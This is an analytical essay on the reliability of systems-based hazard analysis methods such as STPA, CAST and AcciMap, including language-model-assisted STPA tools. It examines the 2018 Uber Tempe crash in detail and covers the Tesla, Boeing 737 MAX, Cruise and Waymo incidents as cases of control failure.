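In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) examined whether analysts using STPA and two other systems-based methods get the same results when they repeat an analysis, and how well those results match a reference. STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant differences between them. Two different analysts are unlikely to agree more closely than one analyst does with their own earlier analysis.

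That study also included Net-HARMS, the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals using it performed poorly, but that pooling each group's analyses significantly improved validity. They also asked experts to review the supposed false alarms, some of which may have been credible risks missing from the benchmark. Because an expert-written benchmark can be incomplete, an analyst may score worse for identifying a risk it lacks.

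Comparisons of methods are harder to interpret because pooling the findings of several analysts can itself reveal more hazards. When a company adds an STPA to its FMEA and finds more hazards, some of the gain may come simply from having another person look at the design.

In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon lists the lack of evidence on reliability and validity among the long-standing problems of systems-based methods. None of these studies measured how closely two engineers agree when they independently apply STPA to the same vehicle. An authority that relies on one team's analysis would have good reason to want this measurement.

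### Analyses drafted by language models

Analysts can use a language model to produce another list of hazards with little effort. In an early test, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to look for unsafe control actions in an automatic emergency braking system and an electricity demand management system. The researchers hoped the model's broad training data would help it identify well-known risks that a specialist might overlook, while the specialist would identify risks too new or too specific for the model.

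Qi and colleagues tried three ways of using ChatGPT, ranging from a single brief request to repeated exchanges with human experts. They compared the output with published human analyses, and two independent teams of experts took part in the experiments and checked the results. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but the researchers concluded that people working closely with it might do better than experts by themselves. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the results more relevant, but also more conservative and less comprehensive. Neither general advice on writing prompts nor more complex descriptions of the system made a significant difference.

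The published analysis of the braking system was not very hard to improve on, though. One of its four unsafe control actions for the brake command is "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard", which omits the context an engineer would need. The experiments also stopped before the loss-scenario step, where the analyst has to explain how things go wrong. ChatGPT in 2023 was much weaker than today's models, so its particular mistakes are now mainly of historical interest.

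*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that leaves less of the work to the language model. The model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action for every command. The model has to fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply, so it can't skip a type. But because the model also drafts the control structure, if it leaves out the remote assistant, for example, the code won't create any slots for her commands.

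With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. If each of a command's four slots holds at most one unsafe control action, 45 actions require at least 12 commands and 183 require at least 46. The total therefore depends heavily on how many commands the model puts in the diagram, and human analysts have the same counting problem.

Tetteh and colleagues list typical errors of such tools, including citing a safety standard that doesn't apply or doesn't exist, and writing a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Automatic checks in the new tool look for vague wording, unverified standards and missing links, among other problems. If any errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer overrides the block and gives a reason. These checks can't detect a constraint that is precise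 and testable but wrong.

The tool can also compare the lists that two models produce. Its first version reported 100% disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. The current version divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common ones such as "the", and counts a result of at least about 0.4 as a match. For the driverless taxi, the entries "taxi pulls away while door open" and "vehicle departs before the door is latched" share only "door" out of eight distinct words, which gives 0.125, so the tool would treat them as different hazards. Comparing entries by meaning instead, with another trained model, raised agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. Any comparison of analyses needs a similar rule for deciding when two entries match, and a difference of this size could easily determine which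 method appears better.

Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse tools like itself. They checked whether the results contained 29 principles that they thought should govern such tools, for example that every request to the model should be logged. A pair of Claude models recovered 26 of the 29, while a weaker pair recovered 15, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The researchers detected the principles by searching for words and phrases, and the results agreed only modestly with those of a language model acting as judge. An earlier apparent jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings, which is a good reason to distrust any single run of such a tool.

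### What a decisive study would need

STPA's developers reasonably reply to comparisons based on counts that the methods have different purposes. As Sulaman and colleagues summarize the argument, FMEA also covers component failures that may harm nobody, whereas STPA covers only what could cause a hazard. FMEA is therefore better for deciding which brake hose to inspect most often, and STPA for working out whether a remote operator will misread a display.

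Some comparisons look at what kind of results each method produces rather than how many. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which considers how each function of a system could go wrong. It examines the analysis process, how interactions between systems are treated, and the criteria for requirements, and concludes in favor of STPA.

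However, the reply that the methods serve different purposes is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more. If their purposes differ, a manufacturer needs several of them, and it is unsurprising that STPA missed hazards that FMEA found on the collision avoidance system. To replace FMEA, STPA would have to find those hazards too.

A decisive study would check the results of several methods against the crashes, near misses and recalls of vehicles already in service. Teams of professional engineers would receive only the documents that existed before launch and would be scored on the share of these problems they anticipated. The organisers would have to use cases the engineers had not heard of, assign methods to teams at random, and give each team the same time and comparable training.

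Someone who doesn't know which method each team used should match the entries and judge the false alarms. The organisers would first have to rewrite all the entries in a common format, because a phrase like "does not provide the brake command" reveals that a team used STPA. They would also have to agree in advance how much each hazard matters. In *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with a regulator and several companies to develop a scale for electric aircraft. A complete loss of customer satisfaction scores 16 on this scale, while minor injuries score 10. That weighting may suit a business, but it would be a poor way to compare safety methods.

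The study should also assign two separate FMEA teams to some systems, and one FMEA team and one STPA team to others. If the mixed pairs anticipate more of the problems, STPA has contributed something that a second FMEA team would not.

This would take many teams. Suppose that, among teams using the same method, the share of problems anticipated has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that the researchers want a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between methods. By a common rule of thumb, they would need about 36 teams for each method. Fewer would be enough if each team used different methods on different systems, as the Stuttgart students did, but three lists per method would still be far too few.

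## The Tempe crash as a test of accident analysis

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car logged how its software classified Herzberg from moment to moment, so investigators can read that part of its process model directly.

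The log appears in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software worked.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane, just under the speed limit. It was dark, but the street lights were on and the road was dry. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk. Radar detected her from about 107 metres away, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The car reported no sensor failures.

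| Seconds before impact | What the software took her to be | Where it expected her to go | Operator and car |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns | |
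| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Too late to steer round; car holds back its braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alert sounds; car plans to slow gently |
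| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It assumed, for example, that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. A few seconds of Herzberg's positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding them. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It also did not assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

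A separate rule delayed the braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld any response for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the software would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car slowed by about 5 mph before it hit Herzberg, mainly because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route.

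Removing the one-second delay would probably not have prevented the collision. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. If it had started to brake at once, it would still have been travelling at between 30 and 35 mph when it reached that point, because Uber limited how quickly braking could increase. With the higher limit Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These are rough calculations from the logged speeds, but they suggest that the software's best chance to avoid Herzberg came earlier, when it was predicting her path.

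The operator also had a chance to avoid the crash. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information from the driving system, but its data show she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

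The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver leaving the curve before the crash site, 3.9 seconds before impact, would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking hard and still stop in time. This estimate is cautious because investigators appear to have subtracted the car's stopping time from the time remaining, without accounting for the fact that a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. A calculation based on distances gives the driver about 2.6 seconds.

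### From the software to the federal government

The facts the NTSB gathered can fill in a control structure, although the NTSB did not use STAMP. Only the prediction software's process model in the table comes from a record. The other process models are inferences from what people did and how Uber designed the system.

| Controller | Responsibility | Feedback | Process model | Control it failed to provide |
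|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and prediction software | Track objects and predict their paths | Radar, lidar and cameras | The object is stationary or moving with the traffic | A timely prediction that she would cross the car's path |
| Emergency-braking software | Prevent collisions without reacting to false alarms | Predicted paths | The alarm may be false, and the operator is watching | Prompt braking, or at least a prompt warning |
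| Operator | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | The view ahead; an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | The car can manage by itself | Braking or steering in time |
| Uber's managers | Control the risks of testing and supervise operators | Videos of operators; records of earlier crashes | One trained person is enough of a safeguard | A second operator; regular checks on attention |
| State of Arizona | Regulate driving on its roads | No application or safety plan required | A person in the car makes testing acceptable | Review of a company's plans before testing |
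| NHTSA, the federal regulator | Set vehicle safety standards | Voluntary reports from developers | Developers can judge their own safety | Compulsory reports and an evaluation of them |

Nearly every safeguard relied on the operator. The braking software left it to her to act. The car's built-in Volvo emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber also put a second employee in each car to take notes. It then moved note-taking to the tablet and left one person to do both jobs, which let it run more cars. The reason for each decision may have seemed adequate by itself, but together the decisions left one person as the only protection against a software error.

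People are poor at monitoring automation. The NTSB cites research on automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that seldom fails. Supervisors become less likely to notice a failure as the automation improves. The operator in the Tempe crash had already completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

Every car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, so Uber's managers could check how well operators were paying attention. They usually watched the videos only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of the operator in the Tempe crash, whom Uber had rewarded for good performance a few months earlier. The company had no dedicated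 safety manager, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did that job as well.

The crash record may also have misled managers. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. Someone reading these records could reasonably conclude that other people's driving was the main danger.

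The public authorities received even less information. At the time, Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing. An order the governor issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement only from companies testing with nobody in the car, and the state had no process for checking these statements. NHTSA invited developers to report on their approach to 12 areas of safety, but did not require the reports or evaluate those it received. By November 2019, 16 developers had sent one, while California alone had given test permits to 62.

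Traditionally, NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A test car in which software drives and a person supervises doesn't fit this division, and neither authority was checking whether the software and the supervisor were safe together.

### What the published CAST analysis found

Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, published a short STAMP-CAST analysis of the crash eight months before the NTSB's final report. Stanton, a human factors specialist at the University of Southampton, wrote it for the RAC Foundation, a British research charity concerned with motoring. He had only the NTSB's brief preliminary report and news coverage to work from. The analysis identifies failures at every level from the car to international bodies, and it overlaps only partly with the NTSB's account:

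| Point | NTSB's final report | Published CAST analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread the pedestrian | Yes, and explains how it lost her earlier positions | Yes, as an early misclassification |
| The software held back its own braking | Yes | No |
| Volvo's automatic braking was off | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisors rarely checked the videos | Yes | No, but criticises training and procedures |
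| Uber removed the second operator | Yes | No |
| Authorities lacked adequate rules for testing | Yes | Yes |
| Volvo let Uber switch off its braking system | Mentions it without criticism | Yes, as a failure of control |
| Paving on the central reservation looked like a path | Mentions it without criticism | Yes, as a failure of control |
| Police had not arrested the pedestrian for drug use | No | Yes, as a failure of control |

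CAST's broad scope produced some useful additions. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to switch off a safety system, and the NTSB made no recommendation to Volvo about this. The brick paving might lead people to cross at a dangerous place, and the city replaced it with rocks after the crash. The point about the police is much weaker, because nobody knows whether an officer had any opportunity to stop Herzberg. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood, but the NTSB could not establish what she had done in the hours before the crash.

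The analysis also gets important facts wrong. Stanton writes that the car's computer called for emergency braking and that nothing happened because Uber's engineers had disabled the Volvo system. According to the log, Uber's software was holding back its own braking. An engineer who read only Stanton's account would sensibly turn the Volvo system back on but would leave the one-second delay and the discarded positions unchanged. Stanton also describes the street as unlit and says there was no SAE standard for testing automated vehicles on the road. SAE had published guidelines for such tests in 2015, which covered operator training and oversight but set no performance criteria.

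Stanton concludes that the failures were mainly of control rather than feedback, although his diagram includes the missing warning to the operator. The NTSB's final report describes two more feedback failures: supervisors seldom looked at the videos, and Arizona had not asked Uber for a safety plan. Feedback therefore mattered more than Stanton's conclusion suggests. He had warned that details might change, and he used the analysis only to illustrate a comparison of methods. But the analysis also leaves out CAST's most valuable question, which is why each person's decision made sense at the time.

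### Eight methods and one crash

The comparison was meant to help choose a method for a British trial of road-crash investigation, which the government supported with £480,000. Britain had specialist bodies to investigate accidents in the air, at sea and on railways, but none for roads, where about 1,700 people were dying each year. Stanton applied eight methods to the Tempe crash, including STAMP-CAST, fault tree analysis, FRAM and HFACS (the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System). He and two colleagues then rated each method against four sets of criteria: how many levels of society it covers, how well it fits seven principles of how accidents happen, how sound it is as a method, and how practical it is.

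They recommended AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s. An analyst first lists everyone who could have influenced the accident, arranged in levels from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. The analyst then puts each relevant decision or event in a box at its level and draws arrows to show which influenced which. The AcciMap of the Tempe crash includes Uber's dispute with California over test permits and the Arizona governor's encouragement to test in his state instead. It also includes the competition to release the first fully autonomous car, a commercial pressure that has no obvious place in a diagram of commands and feedback.

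The AcciMap in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, an academic paper by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues based on the same work, includes 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events. It led to 21 possible recommendations, ranging from new international standards to a rule that drivers put their phones in the glovebox.

STAMP-CAST and AcciMap scored as follows on the main criteria:

| Criterion | STAMP-CAST | AcciMap |
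|---|---|---|
| Levels of society covered | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Principles of accident causation covered | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Evidence of reliability and validity | No rating | Medium |
| Complexity | High | Low |
| Reliance on subject experts | High | Medium |
| Applicability to road crashes | High | High |
| Built-in classification of causes | Yes | No |
| Ease of use | Low | High |
| Time needed | High | Low |
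| Training needed | Medium | Low |
| Evidence of practical impact | Medium | Medium |

No other method covered all six levels. AcciMap won mainly because it was easier to learn and quicker to use, which is a good reason to choose it for police investigators with many crashes to examine. Its drawback is that an analyst can show that a decision mattered without asking what the person who made it knew or believed. CAST requires the analyst to ask this, so an investigator using it on the Tempe crash would ask why a manager thought one operator was enough.

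The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear in the tables. Both the levels and the seven principles come from Rasmussen, which gave AcciMap an advantage, as Stanton acknowledges for the principles. Stanton and his colleague Salmon had each favoured AcciMap in earlier studies, but Stanton had also helped to develop one of the methods rated below it. The RAC Foundation report does not give the three raters' separate scores or show how closely they agreed. Stanton and colleagues also say that most of the methods have little or no published information about their reliability and validity.

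The study also could not test which method finds the most causes, because the same researcher applied all eight to one set of facts. Predictably, the same facts recur in most of the diagrams. Even the fault tree, one of the older methods that STAMP's supporters criticise, includes the disabled Volvo system, the eight-hour shifts, the lone operator's repetitive work and her possible complacency. The broader methods mainly added the role of governments and regulators, which the fault tree leaves out.

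### The operator as the probable cause

US law requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of an accident. It decided that this was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight.

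There is a good argument for putting the operator first among the causes. She was the last person who could have prevented the crash, she had time to do so, and she knew that watching television at work was against the rules. Complacency might explain why her gaze wandered, but it doesn't explain well why she started a programme before the car had reached the road.

The organisational account is consistent with all of this. It starts from Uber's safety plan, which depended on a person doing a task that, according to the NTSB, people do very badly. Managers had already caught 18 operators using phones, so another distracted operator was foreseeable. If Uber had dismissed this operator and changed nothing else, the next one would have sat alone in the same car with the same software.

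The NTSB's recommendations fit the organisational account better than its probable cause does. Of the six, two are for NHTSA, two for Arizona, one for the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one for Uber. The NTSB recommended compulsory safety reports, expert review of applications to test, and a complete safety management system. The probable cause does not mention NHTSA and gives a narrower view of the crash than the investigators had.

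Carl Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) does not use such a ranking. Macrae reanalysed the public investigation reports on the crash and grouped the sources of risk under five headings: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic heading, which concerns knowledge, is useful here. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks and trained its operators to expect them, but its prediction software made no allowance for this, so knowledge held in one part of the company was missing from another. However, Macrae built the five headings from this crash, so it cannot also serve as independent evidence that they are the right ones.

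CAST, AcciMap and Macrae's framework all lead investigators to look beyond the operator, but so did the NTSB's ordinary methods. Careful investigators found most of the organisational causes without STAMP, as they had in the Dutch investigation of the Moerdijk explosion. The systems methods offer a way to make this breadth routine, so that it depends less on unusually thorough investigators. The Tempe crash cannot show whether they achieve this, because its investigation was among the most thorough of any road crash.

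### Could an analysis have prevented it?

If Uber had carried out an STPA in 2017, the analysts would almost certainly have recorded that the car might not brake for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. But Uber already knew about this hazard and relied on the operator to handle it. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians, and operators routinely met real ones.

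STPA might have done more to expose the missing warning. An analyst who asked why the operator might fail to brake would have noticed that the software gave no alert for a second after it detected an emergency. An immediate alert would have been an easy improvement, but it would have come only 1.2 seconds before impact. In research that Becker's team cited for lane centring, distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, so this operator would have had perhaps half a second left before impact.

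The discarded positions were the most important flaw in the software and probably the hardest to find in advance. Analysts would have had to know how the prediction software handled a change of class and to imagine an object that changed class repeatedly. A software engineer on the team might well have thought of this, but the team would have missed it if they had stopped at "the perception software misclassifies a pedestrian". The published CAST analysis stops there, even though its author already knew what had happened.

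One objection to using accidents as evidence for a method is hindsight. After a crash, investigators know which scenario occurred and can trace it back to its causes. Before the crash, that scenario would have been one entry in a long list, like the 1,005 causes in the lane-centring analysis, and managers would have had to choose it over hundreds of others. The Tempe evidence does not show that an STPA would have included the scenario, that managers would have acted on it, or that their remedy would have worked.

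Some criticisms of Uber don't depend on hindsight. Before the crash, its managers had access to the records of phone use and the unwatched videos, and they knew of the decision to remove the second operator, so it is fair to judge them on that information. It is less fair to blame them for not foreseeing the exact sequence in which the software would classify a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle.

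Tests provide evidence for particular remedies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own system. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

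Uber ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. The NTSB reports that the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they revised the software, which makes this result less impressive. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

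No one can run a comparable test of STPA on this crash. The crash is so well known in the field that any engineers who analysed Uber's 2017 design documents now would already know to look for a pedestrian with a bicycle.

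## Other accidents explained as failures of control

Several kinds of control failure came together at Tempe. They are easier to tell apart in accidents where one of them dominates:

| What went wrong | Case | Published control-theoretic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A person stopped supervising the automation | Tesla Autopilot, Florida, 2016 | Yes |
| Automation acted on false feedback | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Yes |
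| Automation made things worse after a collision | Cruise taxi, San Francisco, 2023 | None known |
| Automation clashed with other people's procedures | Waymo taxis, 2025 and 2026 | None known |

"None known" is based mainly on the publication list of MIT PSAS, the university's STAMP research group, which included nothing on Cruise or Waymo in April 2026. The list is incomplete, so someone may have published such an analysis elsewhere.

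The four types overlap. The 737 MAX pilots were also supervising automation, and the Cruise taxi also acted on an incorrect model of the situation. The classification of a case depends on which controller the analyst thinks most needs changing.

### A driver who stopped watching

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into a truck crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. He was using Autopilot, which steered the car and controlled its speed but left him responsible for watching the road.

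The NTSB calculated that Brown had at least 10.4 seconds to see the truck and react, but neither he nor Autopilot slowed the car. He had set the speed to 74 mph, at which a car covers about 344 metres in 10.4 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 128 metres.

Autopilot had not broken down, but the NTSB found that Tesla had not designed it to identify a truck crossing the car's path and that it could not do so, according to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The investigators also found that the design let drivers neglect driving for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Their statement of probable cause nevertheless begins with the truck driver's failure to give way.

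In her doctoral thesis, *Safety Benefit Assessment, Vehicle Trial Safety and Crash Analysis of Automated Driving* (2017), Stephanie Alvarez combined CAST with parts of existing crash-analysis methods to make CASCAD, a method for analysing crashes that involve automated driving. She illustrated it with the Tesla crash. One example can show that a method is usable, but not that it finds more than an ordinary investigation would.

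Brown used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time, and each time only after a visual or audible warning. In STPA's terms (an illustration, not the NTSB's wording), Autopilot was a controller responsible for keeping the driver engaged, and hand contact was its only feedback about him. Brown's responses were enough to keep Autopilot running, but because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road, they provided almost no evidence of whether he would notice a truck.

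Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. An engineer who accepted that explanation would work on the camera. An engineer who took the control view would also ask why drivers could use Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic that it couldn't identify, and why the car monitored the driver's hands rather than attention. Both problems have practical remedies, such as restricting the feature to roads without crossings and monitoring where the driver looks. But the NTSB had identified overreliance with its usual methods, as it did with Uber's operator.

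### An aircraft that acted on one bad sensor

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed twelve minutes after it left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed six minutes after it left Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Daniels (2020), in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*, notes that neither aircraft was more than four months old.

Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wings appeared to meet the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Its original design relied on a single sensor for that angle, so one false reading was enough to make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight.

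Rodrigo Lopes Rose's MIT thesis, *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024), is a CAST analysis of both accidents. Official investigators had already established that Boeing was wrong about how crews would respond to a false MCAS command. Rose asked why the industry's standard safety assessment process had not caught the mistake.

The order in which engineers make decisions partly explains why a single sensor was accepted. They first rate the severity of each possible failure, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. The severity depends on how the pilots respond, and under the standards, engineers assume that pilots follow documented procedures. Engineers who assume that pilots will promptly correct a false MCAS command rate the failure as not very severe, so a single sensor looks acceptable. The final report on the Lion Air crash concluded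 that reliance on one sensor had met every certification requirement, on the basis of incorrect assumptions about the crew.

According to Rose's (2024) workshop slides, which have the same title as the thesis, engineers had written down their assumption that pilots would recognise continuous, unwanted nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist for it. But they had also assumed, without writing it down, that a false MCAS activation would always cause continuous movement.

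MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts of up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could reverse a burst with electric switches, after which MCAS paused for five seconds and could then start again. The checklist applied to movement that "occurs continuously", so a crew had good reason to think they were dealing with a different problem. If they reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree burst, the stabiliser would end every cycle half a degree further out. After four cycles it would be 2 degrees out, even though they had responded every time.

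Rose points out that engineers record assumptions when they have some doubt about them. Nobody doubted this one, so nobody wrote it down or checked it.

Rose also questions the rule for combining the probability of a failure with that of an operational event, such as an aircraft leaving its normal range of flight conditions. The rule requires engineers to make sure that the two are independent. But a false MCAS command can itself push an aircraft out of that range, so an analyst who multiplied the two probabilities would badly underestimate the danger, as with the two brake circuits that share a reservoir.

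This is the most convincing published CAST analysis of an automated machine because it explains how careful people following an accepted process approved a dangerous design. It also suggests changes to that process, while the finding that Boeing made faulty assumptions suggests only that Boeing should make better assumptions.

Still, ordinary failure analysis could have found much of the problem, because a sensor did give false readings. An FMEA row for "angle-of-attack sensor reads too high" leads in two steps to a stabiliser that moves when it shouldn't, and the obvious remedy is to compare two sensors. Analysts would have identified the failure correctly but misjudged its severity, because the severity rating depended on predicting what two pilots would do, and FMEA gives little help with that.

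Rose then applied STPA to the same systems and concluded that it helps engineers check assumptions about human responses and discover new ones. This is weaker evidence than the CAST analysis because Rose already knew how both aircraft had crashed, and because Leveson supervised the thesis.

### A taxi that moved with a woman underneath it

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first and then fled. The taxi stopped on top of her, then moved off again, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

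Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Both firms excluded recommendations on safety engineering. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from the two documents and drew out the engineering lessons in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). His paper is a conventional analysis, not a CAST.

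| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened | How the taxi's software handled it |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She walks across the taxi's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time; the taxi speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Has predicted crossing paths for her and the other car, but does not consider a collision between them |
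| −2.9 | The other car hits her | Continues at 17.6 mph, and from −2.0 tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | Does not brake yet |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath | Begins to pull over a twentieth of a second later |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | Has detected wheel slip, but no trapped person |

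Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but it found that the taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. That is plausible because a car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 18.4 mph needs about 4.2 metres to stop, which leaves a little under 0.3 seconds for the system to respond.

Pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to what developers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense for a taxi that has hit another car's wing, and the software responded as if roughly that had happened. Sensors close to the bodywork had no clear view of the woman. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

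In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action could be written as "the driving software gives the pull-over command while a person is under the taxi". The software's process model included a side impact but no person. The control structure also included remote assistance contractors in Arizona, who had better information. They connected to the taxi's video and sound within about five seconds and could see that it had thrown a pedestrian onto its bonnet. But the taxi was already moving by then, because the design let the software act without waiting for them.

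Cruise's staff called it unrealistic to expect the taxi to track a pedestrian in an accident like this one, and the company's report includes the phrase "insane hypothetical". Few analysts would have predicted that another car would throw somebody into the taxi's path, but they could have found the hazard without predicting that sequence, because any car that hits a pedestrian may end up with the pedestrian underneath. The context table for every command to move after an impact should therefore include whether anyone is under the taxi, and a team could have added that variable years earlier. This scenario was much easier to find in advance than the problem of Uber's discarded positions.

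Koopman recommends that a taxi wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. Waiting would have blocked the road for a few seconds. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have been under pressure to avoid stopping in traffic, since its taxis had made headlines by blocking streets. Moving after a collision and blocking a street are both hazards, and a designer who has been criticised for only one of them is likely to give it too much weight. His later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

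Information also failed to travel upwards. Cruise's incident team first rated the event as a minor collision, based on what the remote staff had told it, though those contractors had seen what happened. Managers raised the rating after two hours, and more than six hours after the crash an internal message stated clearly that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people at Cruise then knew about the dragging, but the company left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging at their first meeting, and it suspended the company's permits on 24 October. A regulator can't control a hazard it doesn't know about, which is one reason to put the regulator in the diagram.

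Koopman warns that both documents probably present Cruise as favourably as possible, and that Exponent's is heavily redacted. Facts that count against Cruise are therefore fairly reliable, but Cruise's reasons for designing the taxi to move immediately mostly have to be inferred.

### Taxis among school buses, roadworks and fire engines

In the United States, traffic must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, so children can cross the road. In autumn 2025, taxis operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the lights were still flashing.

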